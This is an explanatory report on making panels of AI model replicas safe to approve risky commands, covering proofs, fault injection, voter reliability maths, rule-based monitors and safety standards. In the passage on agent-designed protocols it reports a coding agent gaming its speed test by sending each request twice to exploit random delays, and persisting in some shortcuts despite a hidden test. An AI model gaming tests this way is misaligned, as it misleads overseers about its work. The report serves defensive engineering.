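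A machine-checked proof can cover every group size. The engineer chooses an invariant, a statement that should always be true, such as "no correct replica votes twice in one round". The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps. A program called a proof assistant checks the argument line by line. Prifti and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their engine's rules never let an action run before it has been validated. The proof assumes that agents can't forge approvals, so it no longer applies if someone steals a signing key.

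A proof is about a model, and the running code may differ from it. Burgelin and colleagues proved that Bodega, a published protocol for replicated databases, always returns up-to-date values if one optional feature is off. Bodega's code had another flaw, in the way clients retry:

1. A client sets x to 1, but the confirmation is delayed.
2. Another client reads 1 and sets x to 2.
3. The first client gives up waiting and sends its request again. The code gives the request a new identity, so the database treats it as a new command and sets x back to 1.

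The replicas agree on the order of all three commands throughout. A voting layer with this flaw could run an approved deletion twice, the second time on files that no model had voted on.

In 2017 Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and still found 16 bugs, mostly where the proved parts met unproved code. For an AI panel, the unproved code would include the parser, the connection to the model provider and the program that executes the command.

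### Faults in the running system

A simulation can test the real code by running all the replicas' software in one program, with an artificial network and clock. A random number called a seed determines every delay, lost message and crash. The same seed produces the same run, so a programmer can repeat a failure. The simulated clock can also skip waiting periods, which makes hour-long timeouts quick to test.

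A simulation covers only what its programmers included, which is partly why testers missed the bug that stopped the Space Shuttle's first launch attempt. Engineers therefore also inject faults into a complete copy of the system. For a panel of three with a central voter, these five are a reasonable start:

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back one vote until the next command is under discussion | The voter ignores the late vote |
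| Crash | Stop one replica halfway through its answer | The other two can still decide if they agree |
| Stale restart | Restart a replica with yesterday's memory | The supervisor keeps it out of the vote until it is up to date |
| Mixed versions | Upgrade one replica's model or parser | The layer detects the difference and holds back risky commands |
| Equivocation | Send both "approve" and "reject" from one replica | The voter counts neither, or only one under a fixed rule, and raises an alarm |

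Combinations matter as well, since the Boeing 777's bug appeared only after a failure, a restart and a second failure.

Jepsen, a testing project started by Kyle Kingsbury, applies this approach to databases. Client programs read and write data while another program cuts network links, pauses processes and changes clocks. Jepsen then checks whether a correct database could have returned the recorded results. Its 2020 test of etcd, a database that many systems use for coordination, found a bug in etcd's locks. A lock is meant to let only one client at a time use a resource, and each client's claim to it expires after a while. etcd didn't check the claim again after a client had waited its turn, so a client could receive a lock with an expired claim while another client also held it.

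Jepsen's usual faults don't include replicas that send false or contradictory messages. Twins, which Bano, Sonnino and colleagues published in 2020, simulates some of this behaviour without any malicious code. It runs two copies of one replica under the same identity and connects them to different parts of the group. Each copy follows the rules, but together they look like a single replica that votes twice or loses its record of earlier commitments. Twins found no new errors in DiemBFT, the protocol its developers built it for, but within minutes it exposed bugs they had planted there. It also reproduced known attacks on other protocols, including one that exploits a flaw in how Zyzzyva changes leaders.

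ByzzFuzz, from Winter, Buse and colleagues in 2023, alters the messages themselves. It makes small changes, such as raising a message's round number by one or repeating an old proposal, because completely random messages would mostly fail the first validity check. It found a previously unknown bug in the Ripple payment network's software, which the developers confirmed and fixed.

These methods can show that a bug exists, but a test that finds none shows only that the faults it tried didn't trigger one. Testers also need to define clearly what counts as a wrong result. If three correctly functioning replicas approve a bad command, Jepsen, Twins and ByzzFuzz would all record a successful agreement.

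### AI agents that look for protocol bugs

Much of this work consists of imagining an unlucky sequence of events and writing a test for it, and AI agents can now do both. Agora, the system by Liu and colleagues that found 15 new logic bugs in consensus software, divides the job between three agents:

1. The first keeps a record of the bugs found and the scenarios tried, and passes on what might be worth trying next.
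2. The second invents a scenario, such as a replica that restarts while the others move ahead. It has to respect the protocol's assumptions, so it can't have replicas lie in a protocol built only for crashes.
3. The third turns the scenario into a test, runs it and reads the result. It can revise the test up to 50 times before giving up.

Liu and colleagues also gave the agents examples of past mistakes. They collected 816 reports from the four projects' issue trackers and picked out the 34 that concerned consensus logic.

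One of the bugs Agora found was in the same HotStuff code as the forged-certificate bug. Each HotStuff replica keeps a lock, a record of the block that later proposals should build on. The code kept the lock only in temporary memory and reset it to the first block after a restart. Every valid block builds on the first one, so any proposal then passed the check against the lock. A faulty leader could therefore get the restarted replica to vote for a chain that left out blocks the group had already accepted.

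Each run lasted three hours. With the best of four models, Gemini 3 Pro, Agora found 11 of the 15 bugs, at about $40 each. Across all four models, it produced 46 reports, of which 12 were false alarms. Of the 15 bugs, 13 were in research code for EPaxos and HotStuff. The two production systems, etcd and the Sui blockchain, had one each.

The researchers then removed one part of Agora at a time, using the same Gemini model:

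| Part removed | Logic bugs found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | |
| Learning from bugs already found | 3 | All three were in HotStuff |
| The protocol's assumptions | 1 | 107 false reports about protocols built only for crashes |
| The record of scenarios tried | 0 | The agents kept retrying similar scenarios |
| The scenario generator | 0 | 29 lower-level bugs, at four times the computation |
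| The cycle of running and revising tests | 0 | 173 faulty reports |

The same models working alone, with tools for reading code, found 22 lower-level bugs and no logic bugs. This is good evidence that the structure helped, but the difference depends partly on how Liu and colleagues classified the bugs. For example, they count the EPaxos function that fills in one message and sends another as a lower-level bug, though they say it can make replicas' data diverge. The table also gives only one count for each version, so a difference between one bug and none could be chance. The four models date from 2025, and the strongest current models may need less help.

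Language models can also manage fault injection. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, which uses language models to define what a system should withstand, write the experiments and repair the weaknesses. It works on systems that run on Kubernetes, a common tool for managing software across many computers.

### AI agents that design protocols

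Burgelin and colleagues had a coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol design, build and verify a new protocol. They gave it organised notes on 22 papers, a framework for writing protocols, and a library of definitions and proofs in Lean. In half of its 20 rounds, the agent rejected the idea before building it. The designs it built had to be fast enough and then survive crashes. The crash test stopped replicas until only a bare majority remained, and the number of completed requests had to return to 90% of its earlier level and stay there.

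The result was A-greement, a protocol for databases with copies in distant places. In tests with five or nine replicas, its average response time was 12.2% lower than that of the best existing protocol when half of the requests were writes, although its slowest 1% of responses took 13.8% longer. When 5% were writes, the average was 33.3% lower. The whole process, including the proof, took about 24 hours and cost about $199. The proof used over 90% of the tokens and took about 98,000 lines of Lean, while the protocol itself took 8,300 lines of code.

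While building the reference proofs, the agent also found four previously unreported flaws in published protocols. Two were in a revised version of EPaxos and let replicas carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two were in Bodega. One was the problem with retries. The other was in the optional feature, where one client could read a new value from a replica and another client could then ask the leader and find no value.

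The researchers still had to correct the agent's work. A-greement had borrowed ideas from Bodega and inherited one of its flaws. The speed test gave every message its own random delay, and the agent exploited this by sending each request twice and using whichever copy arrived first. On a real network, two messages sent together to the same place would usually arrive close together, so the trick would gain almost nothing. Telling the agent about a hidden second test discouraged some shortcuts but not all.

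A coding agent without the notes, framework and proofs made only small improvements to an existing protocol, and several of its versions stopped working even though a majority of replicas survived. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that consensus research still needs human experts to choose the requirements and examine how a design passes its tests.

Their proof doesn't cover liveness, and A-greement assumes that replicas may crash but never send false messages or restart. A panel that has to tolerate a deceptive model would need a different protocol, though the same approach could help produce one.

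### What changes when the replicas are language models

A language model may fail a test it has already passed, which a database replica normally won't do, so testers have to run each case several times, with and without the fault. If a replica approves a command in seven of ten normal runs and six of ten faulted ones, the fault may have had no effect. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) used 218 tasks and ran each one 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one. The fault in each run was a change to two bits in one of the model's weights.

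Repeated runs are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to test the surrounding code with recorded answers. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that records everything unpredictable in an agent's run, such as the model's answers and tool results. A programmer can later replay some parts from the recording and run others with new code. For a voting layer, the four answers from a past incident could become a permanent test of the voter. In a trial with six recorded failures and simulated models, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code in all six cases.

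Replay works only if the recording includes everything that affects the result. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment for agents. With the same code and documented settings, they reproduced 42. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, they reproduced 68. Most of the extra 26 had differed only in their printed output, so the gap between the two methods shrank to four when Liu and Lu compared just the database changes and test results.

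Recorded answers also can't show how a replica would respond to a new question. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of tool responses isn't enough if the agent requests something not on the list, so the test needs a rule for such requests. If a designer changes the replicas' instructions, the old votes no longer apply and the replicas have to answer again.

### Injecting bad answers

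Testers can also replace a model's answer with a bad one. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) define 15 types of fault for teams of language models and inject them by altering instructions, rewriting answers, or changing how often messages are sent and to whom. The faults include malformed data, plausible but invented facts, and one message sent many times. All three would make useful tests for a voter. Newer models were not always more robust, because models that follow instructions closely also followed the corrupted ones.

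Different programs may handle the same bad answer in different ways. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bug reports, including 12 about empty responses. CrewAI and LangChain, two tools for building agents, usually crashed. In one case Google's Gemini-CLI dropped the user's latest request and carried on. In a voting layer, a crash would stop the vote, but a replica that lost the latest request could vote on the previous command.

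The largest of these studies suggests that testers should focus on answers that look normal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks and interfered with their messages. They counted silent failures, in which the team carried on without any warning and failed later. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The rate was 76.2% when a message was valid but lacked some of its content, and 26.3% when the content was wrong. It was zero when the final evidence never arrived, because a missing message is easy to notice.

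In one example, a checking agent accepted a message that arrived without three required pieces of evidence, because the message was still in the right format. Testers could check a voting layer for the same fault by removing one field at a time from a replica's answer and confirming that the voter rejects each incomplete version.

Smaller experiments had similar results. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed about nine out of ten tests when a tool failed openly, but fewer than half when it returned bad data. *agentchaos sdk* (2026), the page for a fault-injection package with 65 kinds of fault, reports that cut-off answers were among the most harmful faults and the hardest to diagnose, with attempts to identify them as the cause of a failure succeeding only 4.3% of the time.

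A team's structure also affects how much damage faults do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, teams with a second route for the evidence completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for teams without one. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that deliberately faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in a team with a leader above two collaborating agents, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. These percentages don't predict how often a vote would fail, because the teams mostly divide up a task, whereas a panel answers the same question several times.

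### Did the fault actually happen?

A system can pass a fault-injection test because the fault never occurred. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached some faults to tools that each task was supposed to need, but two of the fault types took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials because the agent didn't always call the tool. Counting the remaining trials as passes would make the agent look more robust than it was. The researchers also tested the injector to confirm that it never interfered with normal runs and that each fault occurred exactly once. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 of their 16,200 planned faults because the run ended before the fault could take effect.

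*SSCBench* (2026) concerns tests of whether an agent relies on a false statement despite evidence against it. Such a test is valid only if the agent saw the evidence before it first used the statement. Suppose a tester falsely tells one replica that the "active" directory holds only temporary files, and the replica approves the deletion. The replica failed to weigh the evidence only if it had already seen the directory's real contents.

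Random faults are easier to investigate if the tester can repeat them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector that uses a seed to select faults, records each one and has a setting that passes everything through unchanged. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents another that saves paired records of normal and faulted runs, but users have to compare them by hand.

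### A test plan for three replicas

The plan below is for three replicas, a central voter and a quorum of two. If the replicas counted one another's votes instead, the panel would need a fourth member and a model check of its protocol. Tests that can execute commands should run on a copy of the system with no real backups attached.

| What to test | How | Pass if | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Run all 125 combinations | Exactly 13 release the command | Every code change |
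| Message handling | Generate random sequences with duplicate, late, forged and unreadable votes | No command runs without two valid approvals of that exact command | Every code change |
| Past incidents | Replay recorded answers | The decision changes only where the programmer intended | Every code change |
| Retries and restarts | Explore a small model with a model checker | No approved command runs twice | Every design change |
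| Running system | Inject the five faults in the earlier table, alone and in pairs | The layer decides correctly or uses its fallback before the deadline | Monthly and before each release |
| Bad answers | Give one replica, then all three, empty, incomplete and plausible but wrong answers | The voter refuses incomplete answers, and an outside check stops a dangerous command that all three approve | Every change of model, instructions or parser |
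| Live replicas | Repeat a fixed set of safe and dangerous commands | Rates of wrong approvals, ties and timeouts stay within limits set in advance | Every change of model or instructions |

The monthly interval follows Amazon Web Services guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, which also recommends writing down the acceptable result of each experiment.

The tests need checking too. A team can plant bugs on purpose, as the Twins developers did. For example, it can lower the quorum to one or let the voter count a duplicate vote. If every test still passes, the test plan has a gap.

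## How reliable must the voting layer be for the vote to help?

A well-tested voting layer may still contain bugs. It is worth having if it prevents more wrong decisions than it causes, and the break-even point is easy to calculate for a small panel.

### The break-even point

Suppose three replicas answer a yes-or-no question. Each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. A two-out-of-three vote goes wrong if exactly two replicas are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together that makes:

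3p² − 2p³

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) gives the same formula for computers built from triplicated parts. If each replica is wrong with probability p = 0.01, the vote is wrong with probability 0.000298, about 1/34 of the single-replica error rate.

The voting layer can also fail. Call the probability of this v, and assume for now that a failure always produces the wrong decision. The whole system is then wrong with probability v + (1 − v)(3p² − 2p³). This is lower than p only if:

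v < (p − 3p² + 2p³) ÷ (1 − 3p² + 2p³)

For p = 0.01 the limit is about 0.0097. A voting layer that fails in 1 of every 100 decisions therefore makes the system slightly worse than a single replica, while a layer that fails in 1 of every 1,000 still cuts errors almost eightfold.

The more reliable the models are, the more reliable the voting layer must be for the vote to help. With p = 0.00001, the vote itself is wrong only three times in ten billion, but the layer must fail less than about once in 100,000 decisions. A layer that fails once in 10,000 decisions would cut errors by a factor of 25 for models with a 1% error rate, but with the better models it would make the system wrong ten times as often as a single replica.

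The voting layer will probably fail mostly when the replicas disagree, because even a crude voter gets a unanimous vote right. Three replicas that are each wrong 1% of the time split in only about 3% of decisions. If the voter picks the minority's answer in a third of those splits, the panel is no more accurate than one replica, because choosing a replica at random would also pick the minority's answer a third of the time. The system would still be right 99% of the time, so an operator watching ordinary traffic might not notice the fault.

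The vote also needs reasonably good replicas. If p, the probability that a replica is wrong, is above 0.5, voting increases the error rate even with a perfect voter. According to Lyons and Vanderkulk, redundancy greatly improves parts that are already reliable but does little for unreliable ones. Prifti and colleagues found a similar limit for AI coding agents. Enforcing a process of checks and repairs raised the share of bugs they fixed by 14 to 22 percentage points, but it didn't help a weak agent that fixed only about 15% on its own. They attribute this to such an agent failing at repairs about as often as at the original task.

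### Errors that no voter can remove

Now suppose that a share r of each replica's errors is common to all three, and that the rest are independent. The vote's error rate becomes:

r·p + (1 − r)(3p² − 2p³)

| Error rate of each replica (p) | Share of common errors (r) | Vote's error rate with a perfect layer | The layer must fail less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.000298 | 0.0097 |
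| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00127 | 0.0087 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.0057 | 0.0043 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0000000003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

A common share of only 10% more than quadruples the vote's error rate for the 1% models. It also limits the reduction in errors to tenfold, however good the voter is. In this model, the share of the expected improvement that survives is exactly 1 − r. The 44% that Nogueira and colleagues measured for mixed groups of three would therefore correspond to r = 0.56, and the vote would remove less than half of the errors.

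Several assumptions in this calculation are unrealistic for AI models. Different models rarely have the same error rate. If one replica is wrong 1% of the time and the other two 10%, a majority vote with independent errors is wrong 1.18% of the time, so the best replica alone would do better. Both p and r also vary with the type of question, and an attacker who finds an input that fools every replica can raise r to 1.

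The layer's failures aren't independent of the replicas' errors either. Timeouts and unreadable answers are probably most common on hard questions, where the replicas are also most likely to be wrong. But failures that only delay a decision shouldn't count towards v when waiting is harmless.

### How often to vote during a long task

An agent that works through many steps could put each step to a vote. This stops errors from building up, but every vote is another chance for the voter to fail.

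Lyons and Vanderkulk studied the same choice in hardware, using the example of a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission without a failure. They divided it into modules, tripled each module, and put 99.9% reliable voting circuits in front of every copy. With 67 modules, the chance of success rose to 95%. It peaked at 98.8% with 1,000 modules, where each module was about as likely to fail as its voting circuit. Beyond that, adding modules lowered reliability, which would eventually approach zero. The 1,000-module version needed six times the equipment of the original computer, compared with 3.2 times for 67 modules.

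Those voting circuits were themselves triplicated, but an AI panel would more likely have one voter. If an agent has a 37% chance of finishing a long task without an error, and a single voter fails once in 1,000 votes, the same arithmetic gives a maximum chance of success of about 90%. This occurs when the task is split into about 55 equal steps with a vote after each. Voting more often lowers the chance of success, and shared errors would lower it further.

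### Measuring whether recovery works

An engineer has to know v to use the break-even calculation, but small values of v are very hard to measure. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991), at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked through two examples that depend on coverage, the fraction of single faults from which a redundant system recovers correctly.

The first example has two processors, and if one fails, the system should carry on with the other. The whole system may fail with a probability of at most two in a million during a ten-hour mission. Their figures imply that each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in that time. If C is the coverage, the system's chance of failure is roughly:

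0.002 × (1 − C) + 0.000001

The second term is the chance that both processors fail, and it uses up half the allowance. The first is the chance that one fails and the system doesn't recover. C must be above 0.9995 to keep the first term within the other half. Johnson and Butler calculate that measuring this takes about 20,000 fault injections. At one a minute, the injections would take 330 hours, or 14 days, which they consider acceptable.

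The second example has five voting processors and a target of one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where aviation gets such figures. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about ten million hours in its lifetime. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should happen in that time, each can occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

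Coverage must now be above 0.9999982. Measuring it would take more than a million fault injections, or almost 1.9 years of non-stop testing at one a minute. Johnson and Butler acknowledge that even this is optimistic. A million tests without a failed recovery would give only about 83% confidence that coverage is high enough, and 95% confidence would take about 1.7 million tests, or more than three years.

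Industrial voting systems sometimes fail to recover from a single fault. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three safety controllers failed, although its two-out-of-three design should have tolerated one hardware fault.

Johnson and Butler conclude that engineers should avoid the measurement altogether and make the design simple enough to prove that no single fault can bring the system down. They would choose a design with very few quantities to measure over a faster or more capable one with hundreds. They also warn that the requirements behind a proof may be incomplete, and that the program checking the proof may have a bug.

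In 1991 such proofs needed skilled logicians, and Johnson and Butler thought the reasoning was far beyond AI. The coding agent used by Burgelin and colleagues can now produce a protocol and its proof in about a day, so the effort required is a much weaker objection.

### A simple voter in front of neural networks

The advice also applies well to the voter. For a central voter that counts fixed labels from three replicas, an engineer can prove that no single wrong vote changes the result when the other two agree. Coverage of that type of fault is then known to be 1 without any fault injection.

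Proving that the voter is correct gets harder with every function that designers add, including each recovery step that deVadoss and Artzt propose, such as restarting outvoted modules. To reduce delays, they also suggest letting modules continue before the vote is complete and undoing the work if the vote fails, but this rollback needs a proof too. If a language model judges whether two answers match, nobody can currently prove that the voter is correct.

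The advice doesn't apply to the replicas. Johnson and Butler's calculations cover hardware faults, which engineers generally accept as independent when the processors are electrically isolated. Johnson and Butler handle design errors by proving that there are none. A neural network's wrong answer is much closer to a design error than to a hardware fault, and proving a large model correct isn't feasible.

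A proof can establish that two right votes defeat a wrong one, but an operator still has to measure how often there will be two right votes. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, common errors affect one question in 1,000, and about 3,000 test questions without a common error would support a limit that low. With p = 0.00001, they affect one question in a million, and the test would need about three million questions with known answers. Once someone has proved the voter correct, most of the testing effort should therefore go into the replicas.

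### One monitor instead of three votes

A rule-based monitor is a small program that blocks any proposed action that breaks a fixed rule, such as the rule that at least one working restore point must remain. It doesn't need to interpret the agent's reasons, and it can't propose actions.

Littlewood and Rushby show that such a monitor can support a stronger claim than a second complex system. If two complex systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, an engineer can't multiply the rates and claim one in a million, because some demands are hard for both. A monitor may be simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever make it miss a violation. The argument is then:

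1. A dangerous action gets through only if the main system proposes it and the monitor misses it.
2. The monitor can miss it only if the monitor contains a fault.
3. Whether the monitor contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design. It makes the main system neither more nor less likely to fail on a particular occasion.
4. The chance of a dangerous action getting through is therefore at most the main system's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the monitor contains a fault.

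The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it perfect, and regulators needed it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler.

If an agent proposes a dangerous command 1% of the time and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the probability that a dangerous command gets through is at most 0.00001. That limit applies only to dangers that the monitor's rule describes. With a vote among replicas that share 10% of their errors, the probability is 0.00127. To match that vote overall, the rule has to cover about 87% of dangerous commands. It has to cover 97% to match three independent replicas, but only 43% to match replicas with an r of 0.56. These figures assume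 that the voting layer never fails.

Faults in anything the monitor shares with the main system also have to be added to the limit. If both read the same false list of restore points, the monitor will approve deleting the last real one.

Even a monitor that works correctly can have the wrong rule. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them still appeared healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed, which relates more directly to safety and could have raised an alarm much earlier.

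The other incident was a false alarm. In 1997 an Airbus A300 was in a series of stalls when its monitor detected roll rates above 40 degrees a second. The designers had considered such rates impossible, so the monitor treated them as a data fault and triggered a reset. The rates were real, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. If a false alarm can do this much damage, Littlewood and Rushby would want strong evidence that the monitor has no fault of this kind, for example enough to put the chance of such a fault at one in a million or less.

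A fallback controller, such as a program that pulls a car over, is the other simple option. Like Johnson and Butler's two processors, it helps only if the system detects the failure and switches over correctly.

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-out-of-three vote | One replica's mistakes, including kinds that nobody foresaw | Mistakes that two or more replicas share | Collecting, parsing, comparing and counting answers, timeouts, and a rule for undecided votes |
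| Rule-based monitor | Actions that break its rule, however many models approve them | Dangers outside the rule, and false data that it shares with the agent | The rule, and a way to work out what an action would do |
| Fallback controller | A detected failure of the main system | Wrong commands that nothing detects | Failure detection, the handover and a second controller |

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating AI components as untrusted and checking them from outside, with conventional software where possible. Some checks, such as recognising a pedestrian, also need AI, and they want those AI checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the components being monitored. They admit that for general-purpose language models it is often hard to specify what counts as a correct answer.

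A vote is most useful in those cases, where nobody can write the rule in advance. For the database, the monitor should come first, because it is small and prevents the worst outcome even if every model is wrong. A vote could then deal with dangerous commands that leave a restore point intact.

### What safety standards require

Functional-safety standards set rules for equipment whose failure could injure people. They don't normally apply to a database, but they show what engineers expect from a voter and from a claim that its replicas are independent.

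ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software at level D. Redundancy can also lower the level required of each part, a method called ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. A level D requirement can be split into two at level B, or one at C and one at A. A level C requirement can be split into one at B and one at A, and a level B requirement into two at A.

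Each part must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that otherwise both keep the original level. The same part of the standard, published by ISO (2018), also covers how to analyse dependent failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) adds that the method deals with systematic failures, such as design errors, and doesn't relax the limits for random hardware faults. Systematic failures are the kind that AI models are most likely to share.

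*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes at least three redundant components with different models, training data and development teams. Even then, each component may need the safety measures of the original level. Operators who buy language models from different companies usually can't inspect the training data, so they would struggle to show that it differs.

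The voter needs a safety level of its own. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), neural networks track objects by radar, lidar and camera, and the two-out-of-three voter that combines their outputs must meet the measures for ASIL B. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the general rule that a requirement inherits the highest level among the requirements it serves. A single central voter has no redundant partner, so it presumably can't use decomposition to lower its level. The 2018 paper also notes that ISO 26262 mostly assumes a faulty function can safely switch off, which isn't true of a self-driving car.

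The aviation industry is cautious about giving credit for diversity. DO-178C, its main software standard, has a section on the independence of separately developed versions. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) notes that this section neither discusses nor is meant to allow any reduction in the required software level.

A proposal for driverless freight trains is the most explicit about testing independence. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, conclude that a single machine-learning detector can't meet the required safety level. They use two detectors, and the voter reports an obstacle if either one does. If both report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance. It signals a fault if the detectors disagree for long. One detector uses conventional image processing without AI,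 which makes the two less likely to share errors, but engineers must still confirm with a statistical test that they fail independently.
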